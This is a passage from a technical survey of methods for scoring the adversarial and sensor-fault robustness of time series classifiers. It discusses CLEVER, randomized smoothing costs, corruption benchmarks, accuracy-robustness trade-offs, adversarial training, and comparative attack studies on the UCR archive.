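or reached the edge of the region examined. With more than two classes, the smallest result counts.

On the three-point series from the first section, the score is 0.6. The gradient's size stays below 7.5 within an ℓ2 distance of 0.08, so the minimal perturbation is at least 0.6/7.5 = 0.08. DeepFool's change of 0.21 gives the upper limit. The lower limit is proven because the largest gradient is easy to find for such a simple formula. It is hard to find for a deep network, so CLEVER estimates it by measuring gradients at many random points nearby and applying extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima.

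Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". If a fragile network first rounds its input to 255 levels per unit, its output changes in steps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The gradient is then zero at all of CLEVER's random points, so CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust. Replacing each jump with a very steep ramp satisfies CLEVER's mathematical assumptions, but the random points will still usually miss the ramps. Numerical rounding can have the same effect, and CLEVER gives no warning when it does.

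Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, answered that CLEVER is a white-box tool, so an evaluator who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing gradients, as in BPDA. When they did this for an image network with reduced colour depth, the masking did not inflate the score. The average score for the runner-up class was 0.102, compared with 0.142 without the reduction.

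The reply works for gradient masking that the evaluator has noticed, but it does not answer Goodfellow's main point, because the largest gradient may still lie between the sampled points. CLEVER can help show where an attack has failed, but its score can't count towards certified accuracy.

### What certification costs

Smoothing needs a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify each CIFAR-10 image with 100,000 noisy copies on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, and 110 seconds for each image in ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. At 15 seconds each, certifying the 3,840 test series in ChlorineConcentration would take 16 hours for one trained model at one noise level. Smoothing could also certify ROCKET or HIVE-COTE, which gradient attacks can't test directly, but a slow ensemble such as HIVE-COTE would have to label every noisy copy. *RRISE* proposes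 training a second model to predict the vote counts, so that a single pass yields a conservative radius.

Exact verification does not need the copies, but it becomes slow as networks grow. In 2018, Weng and colleagues wrote that verifying a network of a few hundred neurons could take up to several hours per input. Marabou could easily handle Longuet and colleagues' ten-neuron networks, but classifiers such as InceptionTime are far larger.

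Smoothing also lowers accuracy, because the noise needed to certify a large radius can hide the differences between classes. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 with a classifier whose clean accuracy was 67%. At a radius of 3, their best classifier had 44% clean accuracy and 12% certified accuracy.

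## How is robustness to noise and sensor faults scored?

Attacks and certificates both concern the worst change within a budget, however unlikely it is, but many users of time series classifiers worry more about unplanned faults. Sensors age, drift, freeze at one value or lose contact. *A Systematic Approach for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Models in Industrial Settings* (Benedick, Robert and Le Traon, 2021) adds faults that arise between the sensor and the classifier. Old factories often connect very different machines through one network, and UDP, a common transmission protocol, doesn't resend lost readings or put late ones back in order.

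Tests for such faults take an average over sampled faults instead. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, write the average as

corruption robustness = average over faults c of P(f(c(x)) = y)

where c(x) is the input after fault c. The faults don't depend on the classifier, so a benchmark can store the altered inputs in a fixed file and use it for every classifier. Unlike the small random changes used to measure probabilistic robustness, a sensor fault can move the input a long way.

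Ideally, a score would weight each fault by how often it occurs in use. Those frequencies differ between installations, so designers of a public benchmark have to choose the weights themselves.

### Mean corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich applied this idea to photographs in ImageNet-C. They altered the ImageNet validation images with 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Let E(s, c) be a classifier's error rate under corruption c at severity s. Its corruption error compares it with a baseline model:

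CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_base(s, c)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE(c) over all 15 corruption types. Lower scores are better. AlexNet, an image network from 2012, is the baseline, so it scores 100%.

The division is there because some corruptions are harder than others. *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition* (2019) notes that it gives the corruptions roughly equal influence on the final score. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", but the choice can change the ranking. Suppose a time series benchmark has two fault types, and two models and two possible baselines have these error rates, averaged over the severity levels:

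| | Noise | Missing values | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| Model Q | 30% | 18% | 24% |
| Baseline 1 | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Baseline 2 | 25% | 60% | 42.5% |

With baseline 1, the scores are

P: (20/60 + 30/30) / 2 = 67%

Q: (30/60 + 18/30) / 2 = 55%

and with baseline 2 they are

P: (20/25 + 30/60) / 2 = 65%

Q: (30/25 + 18/60) / 2 = 75%

Q scores better than P with baseline 1, but P scores better with baseline 2. Errors count more on faults that the baseline handles well, because the divisor is smaller. With baseline 1, an error on missing values counts twice as much as an error under noise, while with baseline 2, an error under noise counts 2.4 times as much as one on missing values. If the baseline makes no errors under some fault, which could easily happen on the simpler UCR datasets, the score is undefined. Reporting the plain average as well, as *CEB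 Improves Model Robustness* (2020) does for ImageNet-C, lets readers see how much the choice of baseline affects the results.

A low mCE may only reflect a low error rate on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative mCE, which subtracts the clean error from the corrupted error of both the model and the baseline before dividing. ResNet-50 had a lower clean error than AlexNet (23.9% compared with 43.5%) and an mCE of 76.7%, but its relative mCE was 105.0%, so corruption raised its error rate slightly more than AlexNet's. The two scores correspond to robust accuracy and the absolute drop in accuracy under attack, which can also rank models differently.

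### Noise in time series classification

Work on noisy time series is older than ImageNet-C. Schäfer (2015), in *The BOSS is concerned with time series classification*, complained that researchers had paid surprisingly little attention to noise and assumed that someone would filter it out beforehand. His classifier, BOSS, filters noise itself by sliding a window along the series and keeping only the slowest waves in each window. This removes much of the rapid noise, which mostly affects the fast waves. BOSS then rounds the sizes of the remaining waves to a few levels and writes each level as a letter, so each window becomes a short word. It compares two series by how often each word occurs.

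Schäfer tested this on CBF, a simulated dataset with three shapes. He z-normalised the series and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 1.0, the same as that of the series. BOSS stayed accurate over the whole range, which he labels 0% to 40% noise, while DTW became less accurate from 10%. The result supports his explanation, but CBF is an easy case, since the smoothed InceptionTime network from the previous section also kept more than 99% accuracy on it with noise of 0.8. Schäfer also appears to have added noise to the training series, so the test doesn't show what happens when a sensor becomes noisy after training.

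In 2022, Silva, Abbade and colleagues, in *Machine learning for noisy multivariate time series classification*, varied the noise in the training and test data separately. They used the Epilepsy dataset, in which volunteers wearing a three-channel motion sensor walked, ran, sawed or imitated a seizure. It has 137 training and 137 test series. Trained without noise, the classifiers had these accuracies (in %) at each level σ of test noise:

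| Classifier | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | Average, 0.1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-NN DTW | 93 | 94 | 95 | 79 | 75 | 75 | 62 | 80 |
| ROCKET | 98 | 98 | 93 | 90 | 81 | 78 | 52 | 82 |
| InceptionTime | 98 | 99 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 97 | 68 | 93 |

InceptionTime and ROCKET were equally accurate without noise but 19 points apart at σ = 0.5. With 1-NN DTW as the baseline, the corruption error is 18/20 = 90% for ROCKET and 7/20 = 35% for InceptionTime. The relative corruption error is 16/13 = 123% for ROCKET and 5/13 = 38% for InceptionTime. ROCKET is slightly better than DTW on corruption error but clearly worse on the relative version, because it started from a higher accuracy.

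Training ROCKET with noise at σ = 1 raised its accuracy on test data with the same noise from 52% to 94%, but lowered its accuracy on clean data to 75%. Reports of robustness scores must therefore state whether the model saw the tested faults in training. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the ImageNet-C corruptions and provide four other corruptions for use during development.

The evidence for InceptionTime's lead is weaker than Silva and colleagues suggest. They ran each noise setting once, on one dataset. Their significance test treats the 49 combinations of training and test noise as 49 datasets, although all contain the same recordings. Their formula also adds the same random value to all three channels at each moment, as interference might but faults in separate sensors would not.

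### Lost and reordered readings

Benedick and colleagues tested more datasets, with faults taken from network failures. They trained each of seven classifiers five times on each of 20 UCR sensor datasets and kept the best model for each pair. They then discarded every model with a clean accuracy of 90% or less, because nobody would deploy such a model. This left 53 models on 13 datasets.

One fault swaps 1% to 20% of the readings with others up to ten positions away. The other deletes the same share and replaces each missing reading with the average of its neighbours. Repeating this with different settings and random choices produced 13,250 altered datasets. Nearly all models lost more than one percentage point of accuracy under the swaps. That threshold is strict because one additional misclassified series exceeds it in a test set of fewer than 100 series.

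A plain network without convolutional filters was among the models whose performance dropped least. But it passed the 90% filter on only four datasets, so its average covers different data from the other classifiers' averages. Benedick and colleagues also tried to predict robustness with decision trees, to avoid running every test, and concluded that this was not straightforward.

Their missing readings are a mild fault, because a neighbouring value is usually a good substitute for one lost point, whereas a disconnected sensor loses a whole stretch. *Measuring the Robustness of ML Models Against Data Quality Issues in Industrial Time Series Data* (Dix, Manca and colleagues, 2023) returned to industrial classifiers. It made the perturbations gradually stronger, according to *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026). Like a curve of robust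 accuracy, a gradual scale can show at what level a classifier begins to fail.

### Multiplying scores across faults

The most detailed scoring rules for sensor faults come from forecasting, where a model predicts the next readings instead of a label. Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Robustness*, simulate ten faults in industrial systems, including drift, noise, missing stretches, frozen sensors and irregular sampling. Each fault affects 10% of the sensors, at a severity s that rises from 0 to 1. The scoring has three steps:

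1. At each severity, divide the model's forecast error on the unaltered data by its error with the fault.
2. Average this ratio over all severities and test samples to get a score R(d) for fault d.
3. Multiply the scores for all the faults.

A model that the faults don't affect scores 1. Windmann and colleagues chose multiplication because an average could hide a complete failure under one fault, while the lowest score would ignore milder losses under the others. Three invented models show how much the rule matters:

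| Scores on ten faults | Average | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on all ten | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 1.0 on nine, 0.3 on one | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 on all ten | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.11 |

Each rule ranks the models differently. The product shrinks as the list of faults grows, so scores from lists of different lengths are not comparable. It also penalises the same weakness twice when two faults are similar.

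Across six datasets, the simple linear model DLinear had the lowest average forecast error (0.259) of nine models but also the lowest robustness score (0.28). LSTM, a recurrent network, had the highest robustness score (0.64) but nearly twice DLinear's error (0.502). The scores varied widely between datasets, with standard deviations of 0.25 for DLinear and 0.34 for LSTM.

The robustness score leaves out the size of the error, so it can't show whether LSTM forecasts better than DLinear when sensors fail. If all ten faults harmed every forecast equally, a score of 0.28 would mean a ratio of about 0.88 per fault. DLinear's error would then rise from 0.259 to about 0.29, and LSTM's to about 0.52. Real faults do unequal harm, so the true errors may be quite different.

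### Reporting the worst fault

SensorFault-Bench, the 2026 benchmark by Windmann and colleagues, reports the missing quantity. It has four forecasting datasets and eight faults: drift, weakened signal, noise, spikes, two kinds of distorted timing, frozen sensors and missing data. The severity of each fault varies at random between none and a fixed maximum. For noise, the maximum is one standard deviation; for missing data, it is a gap of half the input. Every model gets three scores, based on the mean squared error (MSE):

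- the MSE on unaltered data
- the highest MSE under any of the eight faults, averaged over severities
- the worst-case degradation, which is the second score divided by the first

"Worst" here means the worst of eight average results. Nobody searches for the most damaging noise.

Two examples show why a user needs all three. On wind turbine data, two models had a slightly lower clean error than GRU, another recurrent network, but GRU had the lowest error under its worst fault. On road traffic data, a naive method that repeats the previous day's readings had a degradation of only 1.21, but its clean error was 1.270, nearly three times the 0.453 of PatchTST, the best model on clean data.

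SensorFault-Bench also provides seven training faults that differ from the eight in the test, so developers can train a model to handle faults in general without using the test faults. Windmann and colleagues warn that low degradation is evidence of robustness only to the simulated faults, and that users should check a model against recorded faults from their own system.

### What would carry over to classification

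Both forecasting benchmarks alter only the input, so most of their faults and severity scales would also work for classifiers of multichannel recordings. The rules for choosing affected sensors do not apply to the UCR archive, where each series has one channel. Because z-normalisation cancels constant offsets and rescaling, an evaluator should apply these faults to the raw recording and check whether the software removes them.

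Scoring robustness takes more care in classification than in forecasting. A forecaster's target is a later measurement, which remains correct even if half the input is missing. But if a gap removes the only part of a heartbeat that distinguishes two classes, no classifier could recover the label, and the error does not measure robustness.

The degradation ratio does not transfer well to classification. A classifier whose error rises from 2% to 10% has a ratio of 5, and one whose error rises from 20% to 40% has a ratio of 2, although the first is more accurate both with and without the fault. ResNet made no errors on the clean Coffee data, so its ratio would be undefined. Clean accuracy, accuracy under each fault, and the lowest accuracy under any fault would be easier to interpret.

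### Do corruption and adversarial robustness rise together?

Adversarial training teaches a model to tolerate small changes at every point, so it should help most against noise and least against long gaps or frozen sensors. The SensorFault-Bench results mostly fit this. Training with PGD reduced degradation on the air quality and wind turbine datasets, where noise did the most damage, but increased it on the traffic data, where missing and frozen readings did the most damage. Forecast errors on the traffic data also fell. Degradation is measured relative to clean error, so it probably rose because clean error fell by a larger proportion than error under faults. The pattern held across three random seeds.

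Saeedan's (2021) master's thesis, *Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Learning for Time Series Classification*, reports that training neural network classifiers against adversarial noise made them more resistant to perturbations absent from their training. In the PRBench results on images, adversarial training also improved accuracy under strong random noise.

Corruption robustness can also improve without much adversarial robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested adversarial logit pairing, a defence that other researchers had already broken. It cut two measures of unstable predictions by about 40% on small images with gradual changes such as noise, blur and tilting. In PRBench, training on random noise also improved robustness to such noise, but robust accuracy under PGD stayed close to zero.

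A good score under noise is therefore poor evidence that a classifier would withstand an attack. Resistance to attacks is better evidence that a classifier would handle small, noise-like faults, but the support for this comes mainly from comparisons of training methods. Those comparisons don't show that when two classifiers are trained in the ordinary way, the one that resists attacks better will also cope better with a failing sensor.

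## Are more accurate classifiers more robust?

A robustness score adds little to a benchmark if clean accuracy already predicts it. Accuracy would predict robustness if the two rose together, or if robustness fell by a fixed amount with each gain in accuracy.

Part of the link between accuracy and robustness is arithmetic. Robust accuracy equals C · (1 − S), where C is clean accuracy and S is the attack success rate, so if two classifiers have the same S, the one with the higher C also has the higher robust accuracy. Two early studies of image networks removed this effect by attacking only images that the networks had labelled correctly, and they reached opposite conclusions about whether more accurate networks are more robust.

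### Opposite findings on ImageNet

In *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) compared eight networks trained on ImageNet. The networks' error rates ran from 43.2% for a version of AlexNet to 25.1% for ResNet-152. For each of the 1,000 classes, the researchers picked ten training images that all eight networks labelled correctly.

Rozsa and colleagues used three attacks, each of which computes one direction and moves the image along it until the label changes. FGSM follows the sign of the gradient, and the second attack follows the gradient itself. The third lowers the score of the correct class while raising that of the most similar class. Fooling the more accurate networks generally required larger changes. For one image of a tiger shark, the second attack needed an ℓ2 change of 15.8 to fool VGG-16 and 165.9 to fool ResNet-152. Rozsa and colleagues suggest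 that accurate networks learn features that keep the classes further apart, which would improve both accuracy and robustness.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, tested 18 ImageNet networks and concluded the reverse. They used BIM and an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which repeatedly adjusts the altered image x to minimise

λ · f(x, t) + ‖x − x₀‖₂²

Here x₀ is the original image, and f falls as the score of a chosen wrong class t overtakes the others. Su and colleagues searched for the settings that gave the smallest successful change, and both attacks succeeded on nearly every image. They then fitted a line to the results of six networks. For BIM, with pixel values from 0 to 1, it was

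mean ℓ∞ change = 0.029 · ln(1 − accuracy) + 0.062

On this line, AlexNet (56.9% accurate) needs a change of 0.038 and NASNet (82.7%) only 0.011. Halving the error rate costs 0.02.

The studies differed in several ways:

| | Rozsa and colleagues | Su and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 8 | 18, with the line fitted to 6 |
| Images | 10,000 from the training data | 1,000 from the validation data, minus each network's errors |
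| Search | One direction per image | Many small steps |
| Wrong label sought | Any, or the most similar class | A random class in the main results |

The search method probably matters most. Searching along a single direction can greatly overestimate the minimal perturbation, and the size of the error can differ between networks. In Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' comparison, for example, FGSM made the more accurate GoogLeNet wrongly appear more robust than CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. Su and colleagues used stronger attacks, so their results are better evidence about these networks.

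Su and colleagues also ruled out one source of bias. An accurate network labels more of the hard images correctly, and these may lie close to a class boundary and lower the network's average distance. The trend remained when they used only the 327 images that all 18 networks labelled correctly.

The fitted line is much weaker evidence of a general trade-off, because it covers only the six networks on the Pareto frontier. None of the 18 networks beats any of these six on both accuracy and robustness, so the more accurate of any two on the frontier must be the less robust. The line would therefore slope downwards even if accuracy and robustness were unrelated across all 18 networks. It describes only how much robustness falls as accuracy rises among the six.

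The networks off the frontier don't follow the line. MobileNet-0.50-160, a small network designed for phones, was among the most vulnerable of the 18, although its accuracy of 59.1% is close to that of AlexNet, the most robust. Within three families of networks, deeper versions were slightly more robust in the ℓ∞ norm. In the ResNet family they were also more accurate (75.6% for 50 layers and 77.8% for 152), which agrees with Rozsa and colleagues. Su and colleagues conclude that a network's architecture matters more for robustness than its size. For a benchmark, the difference in robustness between AlexNet and MobileNet matters more than the direction of the overall trend, because accuracy alone would not have shown it.

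### An example in which the two scores conflict

Both studies describe particular networks, so they can't show whether a better classifier could score high on both measures. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed data on which no classifier can score high on both.

In their example, each input has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones, say 100. The strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each weak feature is 0.3 times the label plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, so its sign matches the label only 62% of the time. Averaging all 100 weak features reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.1, so the average has the right sign 99.9% of the time.

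Now allow an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6. An attacker can shift every weak feature by 0.6 against the label, which moves their average from +0.3 to −0.3 for an input labelled +1. The strong feature can only fall from 1 to 0.4, so its sign stays the same:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the average weak feature | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% |

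No cleverer classifier can combine the two high scores. After the attack, an input labelled +1 usually has a strong feature with a positive sign and weak features centred on −0.3. Clean inputs labelled −1 show the same pattern when their strong feature happens to be wrong, which is 5% of the time. Suppose the attacker also leaves the strong feature alone, so that the two cases look identical. A classifier that answers −1 is then right about the 5% of clean inputs but wrong about the 95% of attacked ones. If p is the probability that the strong feature is right,

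robust accuracy ≤ p / (1 − p) · clean error

With p = 0.95, the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. More training data would not help, because the limit applies even to a classifier built from the exact data distribution.

A budget of 0.6 is large, but the attack requires a smaller one as the number of weak features grows. With 10,000 of them, each has to be only 0.03 times the label to give the same clean accuracy, and a budget of 0.06 is enough for the attack.

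This proves that accuracy and robustness unavoidably trade off in some tasks, but not that classifying photographs or heartbeats is one of them. Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in linear classifiers on MNIST. When they used only features that correlated fairly well with the label, the classifier was robust without adversarial training. Adding more weakly correlated features raised its accuracy and lowered its robustness. This fits the theory, but the evidence covers only linear classifiers on one simple dataset.

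### Are real classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that classes in real image data do not overlap as they do in this example, where Gaussian noise can carry an input of one class anywhere. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. Besides MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and a subset of ImageNet:

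| Dataset | Smallest distance, test images | Smallest distance, training images | Usual budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, the figures leave out a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

If inputs from different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust to changes of up to r. Such a classifier assigns each input to the class whose set of possible inputs is nearest. A change of size r leaves the input within r of its own class and, by the triangle inequality, at least r from every other. For CIFAR-10, half the smallest distance between inputs from different classes is 0.106, more than three times the usual limit on the size of a change.

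The proof requires all possible images of different classes to be this far apart, but the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect closer pairs to be too rare to affect the test sets. The classifier in the proof also needs every possible image of each class. A nearest-neighbour classifier has only its training images, so it does not have the same guarantee.

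A robust classifier can therefore exist even when nobody can learn it from the available data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) makes this objection with a theorem called "No Free Robustness". The theorem concerns a family of tasks. For every task in the family, a learning method always finds a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy, and some classifier has 100% robust accuracy.

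An invented task illustrates the difficulty. Suppose 20 features, each +1 or −1, determine the label through an arbitrary table of 2²⁰ (about a million) entries. The sign of one additional, very small feature also gives the label. A learner quickly finds the small feature, but an attacker can easily reverse its sign. Small changes to the 20 features would not affect the label read from the table, but the entries follow no rule, so 1,000 examples reveal at most 1,000 of them.

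The measurements by Yang and colleagues also may not hold for the UCR archive, where classes may lie closer together. An evaluator can check the distances between classes before training anything. If two test series with different labels differ by no more than 2ε at any point, the series halfway between them lies within ε of both. A classifier can give that halfway series only one label, which cannot match both originals, so no classifier can be robust on both.

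### Training for robustness

Adversarial training is the usual way to make a network more robust, and most of the evidence for a trade-off comes from networks trained this way. Instead of minimising the loss on the training inputs themselves, it adjusts the weights θ to minimise the loss on the worst allowed version of each input, which is a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of max L(x + δ, y; θ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

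In practice, training alternates between the two parts. With the weights fixed, PGD searches for the input change that raises the loss most. The optimizer then updates the weights to lower the loss on the changed inputs. With ten PGD steps, each update needs about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separated the two goals. They start from the identity

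robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is 1 − C. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within ε of a decision boundary, which equals the absolute drop C − R(ε). Their method, TRADES, replaces both errors with smooth functions that a network can minimise. For two classes, labelled +1 and −1, it minimises the average of

φ(f(x) · y) + max φ(f(x) · f(x′) / λ), with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

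where f(x) is the network's score and φ is a loss that is small when its argument is large and positive. The first term favours correct labels. The second favours scores that keep their sign when the input changes, whether or not the original label was right.

The parameter λ sets the balance between the two terms. When λ is very large, the second term barely depends on the network, so training optimizes for accuracy alone. When λ is close to zero, the second term penalizes any change of sign extremely heavily, and the best solution can be a classifier that always gives the same answer.

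Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the most accurate classifier is less robust than one that always predicts the same class. They divide a line into strips of width ε that alternate between two classes. The most accurate classifier has no natural error but a robust error of 100%, because every point is within ε of a strip with the other label. The constant classifier has a natural error and a robust error of 50% each.

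Yang and colleagues compared training methods on real images, with budgets of 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.005 for Restricted ImageNet. Their parameter β works in the opposite direction to λ, so a higher value puts more weight on robustness. Robust accuracy is under a ten-step PGD attack, and all figures are percentages:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | Restricted ImageNet, clean | Restricted ImageNet, robust |
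|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81 | 0.00 | 93.47 | 7.89 |
| Locally linear regularisation | 91.44 | 22.05 | 93.44 | 52.62 |
| Adversarial training | 83.51 | 43.51 | 90.33 | 82.25 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 84.96 | 43.66 | 92.27 | 79.90 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.55 | 46.63 | 90.75 | 82.28 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46 | 48.58 | 88.92 | 82.13 |

Raising β does not always trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, increasing β from 1 to 3 improved both. On Restricted ImageNet, the same increase lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points and raised robust accuracy by 2.4, but the next increase lowered clean accuracy by another 1.8 points without improving robust accuracy.

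Locally linear regularisation, which penalises a loss that curves sharply around an input, gives the clearest case for reporting robust accuracy alongside clean accuracy. On Restricted ImageNet, its clean accuracy is within 0.03 points of ordinary training's, but its robust accuracy is nearly 45 points higher. The attack used ten PGD steps, which is a fairly light test, so a stronger attack might shrink that difference.

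Yang and colleagues attribute much of the trade-off to poor generalisation. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of about 93% on its training images but under 44% on the test images.

Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training to improve generalisation. On SVHN, adding it to TRADES with β = 3 raised robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41% and clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10%, still below the best clean accuracy with ordinary training, 96.66%. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered its robust accuracy by 0.4 points.

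The effect on clean accuracy can also depend on the size of the network. On MNIST, switching from ordinary training to TRADES with β = 6 lowered a small network's clean accuracy from 99.20% to 97.54%. The same change raised a larger network's clean accuracy from 99.51% to 99.59% and its robust accuracy from 86.01% to 98.73%. MNIST is an easy dataset, however. On the harder CIFAR-10, adversarial training still lowered the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 by 11 percentage points in the 2025 PRBench results. ResNet-18 is small by current standards, so this result doesn't show how much larger networks or more data could reduce the loss.

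### Adversarial training on time series

Whether adversarial training raises or lowers clean accuracy may depend on the amount of training data. Tsipras and colleagues found that it raised accuracy with few training images, especially on MNIST, and lowered accuracy once the training set was large enough. They explain the benefit as a form of data augmentation, in which altered copies make up for missing examples. If they are right, the UCR archive should be a good place to try adversarial training, because 20 of its datasets have 50 or fewer training series.

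In his doctoral thesis, *Deep Learning For Time Series Classification*, Ismail Fawaz (2020) tested this on the 85 datasets of the earlier attack study. He compared plain adversarial training with AdvProp, a method from image recognition that uses altered inputs to improve accuracy on clean ones. Batch normalisation layers rescale values inside a network using the mean and spread of the current batch. Altered series have different statistics from clean ones, so mixing them can distort the rescaling. AdvProp therefore gives each kind its own normalisation layers and shares the other weights between them.

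Plain adversarial training gave significantly lower clean accuracy than AdvProp. AdvProp was not significantly more accurate than training without adversarial examples, although its inventors had reported a gain on ImageNet. Small training sets were therefore not enough to make adversarial training improve accuracy across the archive.

AdvProp's result also doesn't show that a time series network can gain robustness without losing accuracy. Ismail Fawaz measured the retrained networks' clean accuracy but not their robust accuracy. A network that classifies with the normalisation layers for clean series may have kept its accuracy but gained little robustness.

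The network that helps align crystals at CERN provides a comparison with both scores. Fink and colleagues took the trained network and continued training it on PGD examples that respected their noise model. The scores before and after were:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.939 | 0.943 |
| Robust accuracy, half the estimated noise | 0.872 | 0.919 |
| Robust accuracy, estimated noise | 0.794 | 0.862 |
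| Robust accuracy, twice the estimated noise | 0.392 | 0.578 |

Fink and colleagues suggest that the altered windows acted as data augmentation because the training set was small. Only one more window out of 296 was classified correctly on clean data, which is too few to support that explanation, while the gain in robustness at the estimated noise level was about 20 windows. PGD produced both the training examples and the test attacks, so the improvement might be smaller under a different attack. They also say that this fine-tuning gave better clean and robust accuracy than adversarial training from the start, but their reported experiments don't include that comparison.

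The two versions of the network have almost the same clean accuracy, but their robust accuracies differ by nearly 19 percentage points at twice the estimated noise.

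## How do time series classifiers compare when both are measured?

The two versions of the CERN network differ only in their training, whereas a benchmark compares different kinds of classifier. At least five studies have attacked several kinds of time series classifier in a single experiment. Li and colleagues covered the whole UCR archive, as did *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Classification* (Kroll, 2025), a bachelor thesis from Leiden University. Kocal and colleagues and *GENADA* each used a few datasets. *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models through Adversarial Attack and Defense* (Galib and Bashyal, 2023) used one recording of brain activity for classification.

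| Study | Classifiers | Datasets | Attacks | Budget ε | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 5 networks | 128 (UCR) | PGD, SWAP and three variants of SWAP | Not stated | Attack success rate and mean distance |
| Kroll | 3 networks | 128 (UCR) | FGSM, BIM, PGD, transferred PGD, one shared change | 0.1 | Absolute and relative drop |
| Kocal and colleagues | 14 networks | 6 (UEA) | Seven, from FGSM to Boundary Attack | 0.1 where the attack has a budget | Attack success rate |
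| *GENADA* | 3 networks | 3 (UCR) | FGSM, BIM, two trained generators | 0.3 to 0.4 | Share of predictions changed |
| Galib and Bashyal | 7 networks | 1 | FGSM, BIM, PGD | 0.1 to 0.3, depending on the model | Accuracy under attack |

An earlier study, *Benchmarking Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Time-Series Data* (Siddiqui, Dengel and Ahmed, 2020), seems to compare defences more than classifiers. Galib and Bashyal say it tests adversarial training, TRADES and another defence on a single classifier, under two white-box and three black-box attacks. *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability* describes that classifier as a simple network with three convolutional layers. Kroll instead describes the study as using three architectures and only white-box attacks.

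### Five networks on the whole archive

Under PGD, TS2V (Li and colleagues' name for TS2Vec) had the lowest attack success rate of the five networks they tested, slightly below MACNN's. The order changed under stronger attacks. SWAP, which pushes a prediction towards the second-ranked class, succeeded more often than PGD on every network, and the gap was largest for TS2V, at 14 percentage points. A variant called FFT penalises slow waves in the change to the input, which favours rapid zigzags. It succeeded slightly more often than SWAP and needed smaller changes.

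Li and colleagues also tested two defences, which add noise to the input or smooth it. The attack success rates were:

| Network | SWAP | FFT | FFT, with noise | FFT, with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACNN | 0.580 | 0.594 | 0.564 | 0.486 |
| TS2V | 0.651 | 0.653 | 0.542 | 0.524 |
| LSTM-FCN | 0.726 | 0.729 | 0.645 | 0.717 |
| Inception | 0.736 | 0.738 | 0.667 | 0.698 |
| ResNet18 | 0.907 | 0.908 | 0.763 | 0.810 |

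Without a defence, MACNN is the most robust network under both attacks. This weakens the paper's conclusion that TS2V resists attacks better because it relies on the overall shape of a series. ResNet18 is last in every column, so its rank is more certain than the order of the top two.

Li and colleagues show clean accuracy only in box plots, so robust accuracy can't be calculated exactly. It still has an upper limit, because a series can't count as robustly correct if the attack changed its predicted label. Average robust accuracy under FFT is therefore at most 41% for MACNN, 35% for TS2V and 9% for ResNet18.

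Adding noise as a defence lowered clean accuracy for Inception, LSTM-FCN and MACNN but raised it for TS2V, which therefore improved on both accuracy and robustness. Li and colleagues judge noise more effective than smoothing against attacks. Their figures support this for three networks, but smoothing worked better for MACNN and TS2V. If the noise stayed on during the attack, it also changed the gradient from step to step, so some of the apparent gain in robustness may come from making adversarial examples harder to find.

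### A network that seemed to resist everything

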